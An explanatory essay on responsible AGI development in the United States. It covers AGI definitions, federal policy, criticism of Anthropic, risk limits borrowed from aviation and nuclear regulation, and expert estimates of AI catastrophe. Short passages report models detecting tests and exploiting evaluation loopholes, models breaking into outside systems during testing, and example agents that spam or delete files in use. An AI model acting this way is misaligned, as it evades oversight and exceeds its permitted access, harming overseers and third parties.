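# Responsible development of AGI in the United States: what it means and what it would require

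## What is being built, by whom, and how American policy has changed

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. A handful of American companies are openly trying to build it, and some expect to go on to build systems far more capable than any person. Such systems could speed up science and medicine, but they could also help someone make a weapon, or could act against the wishes of the people running them. Companies, critics and government officials therefore all call for responsible development, but they disagree about what AGI is, how much risk is tolerable, who should check the companies' work and whether the law should compel anything.

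### Three definitions of AGI

Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on military technology. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with it independently in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind paper he co-wrote. Dozens of definitions have followed, and three of them show most of the differences that matter.

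The best-known definition of AGI is economic. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It is unclear whether physical work counts. OpenAI has also used looser wording, such as "generally smarter than humans" in an older version of *Our vision for the future of AGI*. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had published new principles that put less weight on AGI.

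A second approach defines several levels of AGI instead of a single threshold. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), another paper from Google DeepMind, rates a system by how well it performs and over how wide a range of tasks. An "Emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, and an "Expert" system at least the 90th. The top two levels, as summarised in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), are the 99th percentile and performance beyond all humans. From the Competent level up, systems are compared only with people who have the relevant skill, so a model's written English is compared only with that of literate, fluent adults. A general system's overall level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks, and physical tasks do not count.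 Morris and colleagues think "Competent AGI" comes closest to what most earlier writers meant by AGI. In September 2023 they placed ChatGPT one level lower, at Emerging, although it already wrote short essays at the Competent level.

Morris and colleagues also objected to OpenAI's definition. Some abilities that people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, have no clear price. Law or custom might also keep a system from doing a job it is able to do, so its economic value would understate its ability. They require only a demonstration that a system can do the tasks. Their own scheme is incomplete because it needs an agreed list of tasks, and they acknowledged that no standard one existed.

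The third definition comes from the psychology of testing. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) calls an AI an AGI if it matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes ten broad abilities, including reasoning, reading and writing, visual processing and the storage of long-term memories, from a long-established theory of human intelligence built on a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10%, and a system that scores 100% is an AGI. Two OpenAI models that are now old, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025), scored 27% and 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories. The paper recommends publishing all ten results because a system could score 90% and still have a form of amnesia. A newer framework by Burnell and colleagues also has ten faculties, though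 not quite the same ones, and likewise compares a system with a sample of adults on each faculty separately.

The three definitions can classify the same system differently. Suppose an AI office assistant performs at the median of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks and can learn a new procedure during a session, but keeps nothing when the session ends. On the DeepMind ladder it is a Competent AGI. It does not meet OpenAI's definition, because it only equals the typical professional, and it fails the cognitive test, because a zero for memory storage caps its score at 90%. Now suppose its engineers improve it until it does most paid work better than nearly anyone, using notes that it rereads each morning to make up for the missing memory. It then meets OpenAI's definition, but its cognitive score still cannot exceed 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues would doubt that notes could work this well.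 They call such workarounds "capability contortions" and expect them to fail on jobs that build on weeks of accumulated context, though that engineering prediction could turn out to be wrong.

The choice of definition can have financial and legal consequences. OpenAI and its partner Microsoft reportedly considered defining AGI as an AI able to generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) argues that whoever sets the definition also decides when a contract clause or regulation takes effect, so the public should ask who wrote it and who gains from it. He used five families of definition to test the claim that existing systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only the performance-based family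 supported it. He did the scoring alone, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the result is more useful as an illustration of how the definition affects the answer than as a verdict on current models.

One response is to leave AGI out of policy. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends watching for three particular abilities: sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. A model with any one of them could threaten national security and still not qualify as AGI because it cannot fold clothes. These abilities seem a sounder basis for rules, because a regulator can test for skill in virology without first settling what general intelligence is.

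### Frontier models, alignment and superintelligence

Rules and company policies more often refer to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A frontier model from 2023 is ordinary now. "General-purpose" means that one model can handle many kinds of task, from drafting a contract to debugging software. The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta (Muse) and SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's xAI and its Grok models. Nvidia sells many of the chips the industry uses to train its models.

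The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found in February that AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps, could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. By late 2026 the best models often finished software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI had proved mathematical conjectures open for generations.

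None of the three definitions of AGI covers what a system will do with its abilities. That depends on its alignment, the degree to which it pursues what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is watching. Burnell and colleagues separate what a system can do from what it tends to do, and leave its tendencies to other tests. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives small examples of alignment failures. An agent whose goal is to get more replies to its emails starts sending spam. Another, asked to clear out old files, deletes ones still in use because their names contain the word "old". Greater capability does not by itself fix such faults, and it can make them more harmful because people give capable agents more important work.

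Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every field. No such system exists, though the leading models already surpass most experts at some tasks. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of a system a thousand times smarter than they are (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

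"Super Intelligence" has had a second, official meaning since 29 September 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to use it, or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The order did not change existing rules, contracts or grants, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. It also kept the legal definition, so SI means whatever the US Code already calls artificial intelligence. That definition covers roughly any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set, so it includes programs that recommend films. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress.

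The White House argues that the old name undersells systems that now do much more than imitate human thought. But the change has caused confusion. Giella found both terms side by side on the websites of the State and Energy departments, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered his state's agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". When Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence, he meant hypothetical superhuman systems, but under the order's definition such a ban would outlaw the film recommender.

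### From training to release

A frontier model goes through four stages. The first, training, has two parts. In pre-training, a developer's computers run enormous amounts of text and other data through the model and adjust billions of internal numbers, called weights, until it is good at predicting what comes next. Post-training turns the model into a usable assistant by having people or other models grade its answers and by training it on problems whose solutions a computer can check. Bengio and colleagues found that a growing share of recent progress comes from post-training and from giving a model more computing time before it answers. The size of the pre-training run is therefore a weaker guide to a model's abilities than it used to be.

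Developers then test what the model can do, including whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon, and look for signs of misalignment. In 2025 several companies could not rule out that new models would give novices meaningful help with such weapons, and they released the models with additional safeguards. The tests have become harder to trust because models now more often detect that they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed.

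Internal use is the stage that outsiders see least. A company's staff use the model before its release, or without ever releasing it, for tasks such as writing code and running experiments, some of which help build the next model. Even before the public has access, harm is possible if the model can reach the company's own computers or if a thief copies its weights. Descriptions of AI development often skip this stage. For example, the six-phase life cycle that Syed and colleagues propose for AI agents runs from specification and design through training and evaluation to deployment and monitoring, with no separate phase for internal use.

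The last stage is release. Most American developers let customers use their best models over the internet but keep the weights private, so they can watch for misuse and withdraw a model that causes trouble. If a developer publishes the weights instead, anyone can copy and alter the model, and nobody can recall it. The stages overlap, since developers test models during training and keep adjusting them after release.

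### Federal policy since 2023

The federal government began by asking AI companies for voluntary commitments. In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) promised the Biden White House that they would test models before release, partly with outside experts, protect unreleased weights from theft, and share information about risks. There was no specific penalty for breaking these commitments.

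The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), signed on 30 October, added legal requirements. President Biden wrote in it that AI held "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril". He used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents some power over private industry, to require reports from companies training the largest models, those using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. These companies had to tell the government about their training plans, their protection of the model weights and the results of their safety tests, but they did not need permission to train or release a model.

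Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the reporting duty. Three days later he signed a replacement, printed in the Federal Register (2025), which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave officials 180 days to write a plan. The AI Action Plan, released in July, mainly called for removing "onerous regulations" that held the country back, according to the summary in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The plan also gave the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, the job of evaluating frontier models for national security risks. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

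In 2026 the administration moved partway back toward oversight. Trump's June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), again rejects "overly burdensome regulation" but also acknowledges "new national security considerations" that call for coordinated action by federal agencies. In September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and outside audits that he called "morally binding" (The News International, *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

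No comprehensive federal statute governs frontier models, though several bills were before Congress in early December 2026. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which supplies the government's definition of AI, mainly coordinates federal research. Executive orders are a poor substitute because they can direct federal agencies but can't command private companies without a statute, and a new president can cancel them in a day. American developers' binding duties therefore come mostly from state laws and from general law that applies to any business, such as negligence law.

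## What "responsible" means when the product could cause a catastrophe

With so few binding federal rules, much of the American debate is about whether developers are behaving responsibly, and people use "responsible" in at least four senses. Suppose a company builds a dam above a town. It takes due care if its engineers survey the rock, test the concrete and look for leaks. It is answerable for the results if it would admit fault and pay for the damage if the dam failed. It has permission if the townspeople, or a government that represents them, have agreed to the dam. And it aims at a good outcome for society if it builds the dam to provide benefits such as cheap electricity and fewer floods.

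A company can meet some of these standards and fail others. It might build well without asking the town, or get the town's agreement and then use bad concrete. In most industries such gaps do limited damage, because firms learn from small failures, injured people can claim compensation, and customers who dislike a risk can buy something else. These safeguards work poorly for a catastrophe. A developer cannot learn by trial and error from an event that happens once, no company could afford to compensate for millions of deaths, and most victims of an AI-designed pandemic would never have used the product. Taking care beforehand and getting permission from the people exposed therefore matter more, because the harm may be irreversible and leave nobody to compensate.

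### A definition based on risk and evidence

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, defined responsible development in a way that suits dangerous products well. The risks of harm from an AI system must be "at levels most people would consider tolerable", given how severe the harm would be, and people must also find the amount of evidence behind those risk estimates acceptable.

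How much risk is tolerable depends on how severe the harm would be. A 1% chance that a chatbot ruins a dinner is tolerable, but a 1% chance that it helps start an epidemic is not. Askell and colleagues add in a footnote that the risk of irreversible catastrophe must generally be very low, whether it comes from accidents, misuse or wider effects on society such as military conflict.

The condition about evidence rules out lucky guesses. Two developers might each put the chance of their model contributing to an epidemic at one in a million, one after months of testing with virologists and the other by making the number up. Even if both figures are right, only the first developer has acted responsibly. Askell and colleagues expect a responsible company to test its systems during development, study their likely social effects before release, and be willing to delay a release or abandon a project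 that can't meet a high standard of safety.

Askell and colleagues' definition of responsible development is mainly a standard of care, and it applies to what a developer knew and did, not to how things turned out. It borrows a little from the idea of permission, since the measure is what most people would tolerate. But a developer could meet it by guessing public opinion correctly, without asking anyone, and a majority might tolerate a risk that falls mostly on other people. Askell and colleagues hope that development will "ideally" benefit society as well as being low risk. They discuss liability as an incentive to be careful, not as part of the definition.

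### What companies usually mean by "responsible AI"

In corporate use, "responsible AI" usually refers to fairness, privacy and transparency. The AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023, is typical. It calls for systems that are reliable, safe, secure, accountable, explainable, fair and protective of privacy. A bank that followed it when building a loan model would check whether the model rejected equally creditworthy applicants at different rates by race, whether it leaked customers' data, and whether staff could explain a rejection.

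A frontier model could pass every one of those checks and still help a novice make a pathogen, and a model that reliably refuses to discuss pathogens might discriminate against loan applicants. NIST's framework advises organisations to stop developing a system that presents catastrophic risks until they can manage them, but it leaves the hard part, deciding how much risk to tolerate, to each organisation.

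Some critics think AI companies have neglected everyday harms. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, argues that Anthropic's safety policy has focused too much from the start on possible future catastrophes and too little on the errors and misuse of current chatbots. Criminals have already used Claude in fraud schemes, and recently to steal Mexican government data. The complaint about priorities is fair, but "responsible" can cover both kinds of harm. Askell and colleagues' definition does, with examples ranging from biased credit decisions to autonomous weapons that accidentally escalate a war.

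### Three test cases

Suppose a developer spends months testing a model, pays outsiders to attack it and fixes what they find. After release, a criminal discovers a technique that nobody had thought of and uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers. The developer took due care, so by Askell and colleagues' definition it may have acted responsibly despite the harm. It still has to answer for that harm by reporting what happened, helping the hospital and closing the gap. If its next model is open to the same technique, the developer can no longer offer the excuse that the technique was unknown.

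Smaller incidents of this kind have already happened. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that during testing one of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic has reported that Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems in evaluations (City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* describes both). Disclosing an incident is part of being answerable for it, but whether the companies were careful depends on how they had isolated the models beforehand.

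A developer that skips safety tests acts irresponsibly even if no disaster follows, because the people it exposes to the risk have reason to object before the first release. A court that awards damages for injuries would have no injury to compensate in that case. When disasters are rare, a clean record is weak evidence of good conduct, and it is close to worthless as a defence for products that could kill very large numbers of people. If a reckless release carries a 5% chance of disaster, about 19 out of 20 developers that make one will have clean records. If one of them makes ten such releases, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%.

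The hardest case is a developer that follows every standard practice in an industry whose standards are too low. Askell and colleagues explain how standards can end up too low. Customers cannot judge the safety of a complex model, so they don't pay more for a safer one. Some of the harm falls on people who bought nothing, as when a car with faulty brakes hits a pedestrian. And if being first to market is valuable, each company loses by taking time over safety unless its competitors do the same. The companies might therefore fail to make the industry safer even if all of them would prefer it.

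There is evidence that the AI industry's standards are too low. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades the main developers. Its *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that even the best companies lacked concrete safeguards, independent oversight and credible long-term plans for managing risk. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave three companies failing grades: xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral. Mistral objected, in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), that the grading penalises companies that publish their weights, and that letting a few firms decide privately what is safe is itself a risk. That is a reasonable point about how to compare companies, but it doesn't excuse the shortcomings of the highest-graded ones. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes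 how standards can keep falling, because looser commitments speed up development and faster development pressures everyone to loosen commitments further.

Common practice therefore can't define due care. American courts take roughly the same view, treating industry custom as evidence of reasonable care but not as proof. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, applies the point to Anthropic in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). He credits the company with a relatively strong safety culture but calls it inadequate, since even the best available company can fall short.

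### What experts thought developers should do in 2023

If the industry's habits are a poor guide, independent experts might supply a better one. The best-known survey of them is now dated. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler et al., 2023) asked specialists between 26 April and 8 May 2023 what companies trying to build AGI should do. Of the 92 people invited, 51 replied. Respondents could choose more than one sector, and 25 chose AI labs, 13 academia, 13 think tanks or nonprofits, and a few chose others. They rated up to 50 practices on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

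On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with each practice, and a majority supported 49 of the 50. Seven practices won the agreement of 98%, which means all but one person:

- assessing risks before release
- testing for dangerous capabilities
- audits of models by third parties
- red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its faults
- restrictions on how customers may use a model
- monitoring of systems and their uses
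- internal review of research before publication

Support was weakest for practices that would involve people outside the lab before a release. Notifying other labs scored 0.4, and notifying the government and notifying affected parties each scored 0.9. More than a fifth of respondents answered "I don't know" about notifying affected parties. Respondents agreed almost unanimously that labs should take care, but they were much less enthusiastic about telling people about a risk, which is a much smaller step than asking their permission. Lab employees gave notifying a government an average of 0.5, against 1.5 among academics. They were also less supportive than others of pausing when tests find a dangerous capability (1.4 against 1.9). The groups were small, and neither difference was statistically significant.

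The survey is weaker evidence than the 98% figures suggest. Schuett and colleagues chose whom to invite and acknowledge that they probably favoured experts they already knew. They included few specialists from aviation, nuclear power or other industries with long experience of preventing disasters, and they didn't ask respondents to explain their answers. They suspect that the abstract wording raised agreement. Almost anyone can support "third-party audits" before someone specifies who the auditor is, what it may see and whether it can stop a release. Respondents also suggested 50 practices that the list had left out.

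Several of the most popular practices are now routine. By 2023 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had begun testing for dangerous capabilities, and by 2025 such tests were leading companies to add safeguards to new models. Third-party audits have also advanced. In 2023 OpenAI had only announced plans for them, but the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index ranks it first for risk assessment, partly because it works with various outside testers. The six companies in the September Accord also promised outside audits. Schuett and colleagues found no public information on whether labs reported safety incidents, but since January 2026 California has required the largest developers to report serious ones.

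Progress on other practices is slower or has reversed. In 2023 no lab appeared to have a board risk committee, a chief risk officer or an internal audit team; OpenAI's board set up a safety and security committee in 2024. Pausing when tests find a dangerous capability had an average score of 1.6 in the survey, but in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Some developers now give CAISI models to test before release, which goes further than the survey's lukewarm support for notifying the government suggested. Nobody has worked out a standard way to notify or consult the public.

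### Is Anthropic a safe AI company?

Anthropic has presented itself as the most responsible of the leading developers, so it is a good company on which to test these distinctions. In November 2026 it sold shares to the public for the first time, raising more than $81 billion in the largest such offering on record. The day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which rests on four claims:

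- Anthropic warns that recursively self-improving AI, meaning AI that does the work of building better AI, could concentrate power and escape human control, but it is racing to build it first.
- It uses its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public.
- It has quietly weakened its safety pledges.
- It has lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests.

The statement concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" and urges people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power". An introduction acknowledges that Anthropic's rivals are also racing, but singles out Anthropic as the only one that portrays itself as a safety company.

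*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel Prize-winning economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and three Fields Medal-winning mathematicians. The leaders of groups that want to pause AI signed, and so did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build it as fast as possible. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) also identifies AI ethicists and advocates of open models among the signers. This mix shows that hostility to Anthropic extends well beyond people worried about extinction. The list of signers isn't strong evidence for each claim, because an accelerationist and a pause campaigner presumably signed for different reasons, and some signers run other AI companies.

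The claims are not equally well supported. Anthropic does give the warnings. In its prospectus, it told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and the Future of Life Institute (2025) lists four of Anthropic's co-founders as signers of an earlier statement on the risk of extinction. Whether Anthropic is racing depends partly on what would count as not racing. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) criticises what it calls a reckless attempt to build self-improving AI, and the group says Anthropic has pitched the technology to investors as a core advantage. Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, said Anthropic and OpenAI cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety. That month, Anthropic called for the whole industry to find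 a lawful, verifiable way to pace the release of powerful models, which a company could sincerely want while still racing until one is found.

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) argues against the popular theory that AI companies exaggerate the danger to sell their products. Their leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and researchers with no stake in those companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. This is convincing evidence that the warnings are sincere, but it only partly answers the criticism that "responsible" is branding. Anthropic could believe every word and still profit from a reputation for safety that its conduct doesn't justify.

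The weakened pledge is documented, but the claim about lobbying is harder to judge. In October the press obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, said that the draft put the company's published proposals into legal language and left out some things it would eventually like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026) argued in response, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, that circulating such a draft signalled a willingness to accept weak terms. Anthropic has also disagreed with Google and OpenAI over a Massachusetts proposal to make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months, The Information reported in *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. So Anthropic doesn't always lobby for what the rest of the industry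 wants, though a strict rule can also benefit a company that can afford to comply with it.

Anthropic's fullest defence came ten days after the statement, from a spokesperson who didn't mention it. The spokesperson said in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) that the company has tried to create a "race to the top" on safety by showing that a developer can build AI carefully and succeed commercially, so that other companies have to compete on safety too. The spokesperson added that Anthropic remains committed to putting safety first while maximising the benefits for humanity.

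This defence relies on care, on aiming at a good outcome, and on the familiar argument that a less careful developer would otherwise win. The statement disputes the care with the word "reckless", but its complaint about amassing power is mainly that nobody authorised one company to take this gamble for everyone else. Coxon makes the same kind of objection in charging that AI labs are gambling with people's lives. Both sides can therefore be partly right. Anthropic might be the most careful developer in the world and still have no one's permission, and evidence about its safeguards wouldn't answer that objection.

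Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the signers, argues in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (posted as So8res, 2026) that Anthropic's own reasoning implies a further duty. He isn't sure whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because one can do it more safely than the competition. But he thinks that anyone who does so takes on a greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. By this standard, Anthropic's support for industry-wide pacing counts in its favour, but the company should also be judged on whether it is doing everything it can to bring pacing about.

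Askell and colleagues' definition depends on whether most people would tolerate the risk and accept the evidence, so it gives Anthropic less credit for being better than its rivals. The company's own statements make that tolerance and acceptance hard to show for superintelligence. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that when Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Anthropic deserves credit for such candour, but Hubinger was also admitting that some of the evidence is missing. Investors who read the warning in the prospectus could decide not to buy the shares, but Anthropic offered no such choice to people who own none and face the same danger.

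## How much risk is acceptable, and who may decide

Askell and colleagues ask whether most people would tolerate a risk, and the answer depends first on how large the risk is. Engineers usually measure risk by multiplying the probability of a harm by its severity. For example, if an AI accident would kill a million people, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year when the annual chance of the accident is 1 in 1,000, and one death a year when it is 1 in 1,000,000.

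An expected toll is an average over many imagined years, but in any actual year either nobody dies or a million people do. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one accident that kills a million people is about 4.9% at the higher probability and 0.005% at the lower.

Multiplying the probability of a disaster by its death toll lets a regulator compare very different dangers. But this method treats a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of losing a million people as no worse than 1,000 separate accidents a year, each killing one person, even though engineers can learn only from the separate accidents. Similarly, a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing all 8 billion people comes to 8,000 expected deaths a year, far fewer than the roughly 40,000 people who die on American roads. That comparison leaves out that road deaths can fall the next year, while extinction would be permanent and would prevent all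 future lives. A rule for irreversible harm therefore needs a separate limit on the probability, however low the expected toll.

### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets stricter limits for worse failures. *System Design and Analysis* (FAA, 2024), its guidance for airliners, limits failures that might injure passengers to about one in 100,000 flight hours. The limit is about one in 10 million hours for failures that could kill a small number of people. Catastrophic failures, which kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, are limited to about one in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight.

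The billion-hour figure comes from Concorde. In the 1960s British officials put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that 10% of them came from design faults in aircraft systems. They concluded that such faults should cause a severe accident less than once in 10 million hours. Checking every hazard against a shared total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and limited each to one in a billion flight hours. The limit began with the accident rate of the day and two rough assumptions. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept it because aircraft designed under it have proved acceptably safe in service.

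The FAA doesn't accept a low calculated probability alone as proof of safety. With narrow exceptions, aircraft must be designed so that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. A manufacturer also can't rely on a calculation of one in a billion if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

Nuclear regulators worked for three decades without numerical safety goals. In 1954 Congress required "adequate protection" of the public and left the regulator to define it. Until 1975 nobody had a method for estimating the probability of a reactor accident, so engineers assumed severe conditions, enclosed reactors in containment buildings and favoured sites away from cities. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, an advisory committee drafted numerical goals for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The commission held workshops with industry, universities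 and public interest groups, invited public comments and ran a two-year trial before adopting a final policy in 1986, according to Hossein Nourbakhsh's history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (NRC, 2025).

The policy compares nuclear risk with risks that people already face. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of dying of cancer. An American's yearly chance of accidental death was then about 5 in 10,000, so the first goal allows an added risk of about 5 in 10 million. The commission thought this low enough that neighbours would have no special concern about the plant. Its two engineering benchmarks are a yearly chance per reactor of less than 1 in 10,000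 for severe core damage and less than 1 in 1,000,000 for a large release of radioactive material. The commission uses these figures to help judge whether its regulations are strict enough, not as conditions of a licence.

The advisory committee had also tried to correct the weakness in expected tolls. Its 1980 draft gave extra weight to rare accidents with many early deaths, using a "risk aversion" coefficient of 1.2. The coefficient is an exponent, so an accident that kills 1,000 people counts as about 4,000 deaths (1,000<sup>1.2</sup>), and one that kills a million counts as nearly 16 million. The 1986 goals have no such weighting.

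Even settled standards remain open to political argument. In July 2026 the NRC proposed dropping the principle that radiation exposure should be "as low as reasonably achievable", even below the dose limits, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC*. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected in *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026) that the change would expose workers and the public to more radiation to save the industry money.

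### When nobody can measure the probability

An aircraft engineer can estimate how often a pump fails and combine that figure with others. Nobody has a comparable figure for how often a model will evade its developer's control, or how often criminals will use one to make a weapon. Suppose, in the worked example, that a developer's safety analysis puts the chance of the million-death accident at 1 in 1,000,000 a year, but there is a 1% chance that the analysis is badly wrong and the true figure is 1 in 1,000. The expected toll rises from one death a year to about 11, almost all of it from the possibility of a mistake. Having outsiders look for errors in the analysis would then be much more useful than refining the estimate. If nobody can say how likely a mistake is, nobody can give a defensible figure for the expected toll.

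Regulators have dealt before with risks they could not measure. The NRC left sabotage and the theft of nuclear material out of its 1983 goals because it had no basis for measuring those risks, though it intended to do whatever was necessary to keep them very low. The FAA cannot calculate the probability of failures in an emergency evacuation because evacuations differ too much, so it requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations for the equipment. Capability thresholds in AI work similarly because they call for safeguards once a model has a dangerous ability, whatever the probability of disaster.

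Waiting for better measurements is also a decision. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Waiting is often sensible when the harm is reversible, but less so when the conclusive data would come from the catastrophe itself.

### Expert estimates of an AI catastrophe

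Because there are no failure rates to draw on, researchers have asked people to judge the risk. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts ran the largest such survey, of 2,778 AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the exact wording and results of one of its questions about extinction, and *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how AI models answered the same question. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* covers people who attended a 2026 meeting on threats to humanity's survival, and *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus. The table also includes a 2022 tournament that compared specialists with superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events.

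| Who answered | Date | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers | 2023 | AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment"; no deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| 59 AI safety leaders and thinkers | February 2026 | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100; AI not specified | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| Metaculus users | March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction by 2100 | Mean 5%, about 3 points of it from AI |
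| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | AI killing over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | Median 2.1% |
| Tournament specialists | 2022 | Same as above | Median 12% |
| 241 language models | 2026 | Same question as the 2023 survey | Median 10% |

More recent forecasts cover a broader category of harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that experts and superforecasters surveyed between 19 May and 10 June 2026 judged a major AI-driven harm event more likely than not by 2050. Such an event could fall far short of extinction, so the result doesn't contradict the low figures in the table.

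The choice of respondents explains part of the spread. A commenter on the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* pointed out that people who think AGI is far away are less likely to become AI safety leaders. The 2023 survey is less affected by this problem. According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts assigned questions at random, so the 1,321 people who got this one had not picked it out of a special interest in extinction, though they had all chosen to take the survey.

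How a survey frames its questions also matters. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objects that the 2023 questions promote the idea of an existential threat. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey that avoided this problem by asking more than 4,000 researchers an open question about what worried them most. Only 3% gave priority to existential risks. The two results are compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about fraud or unemployment this year.

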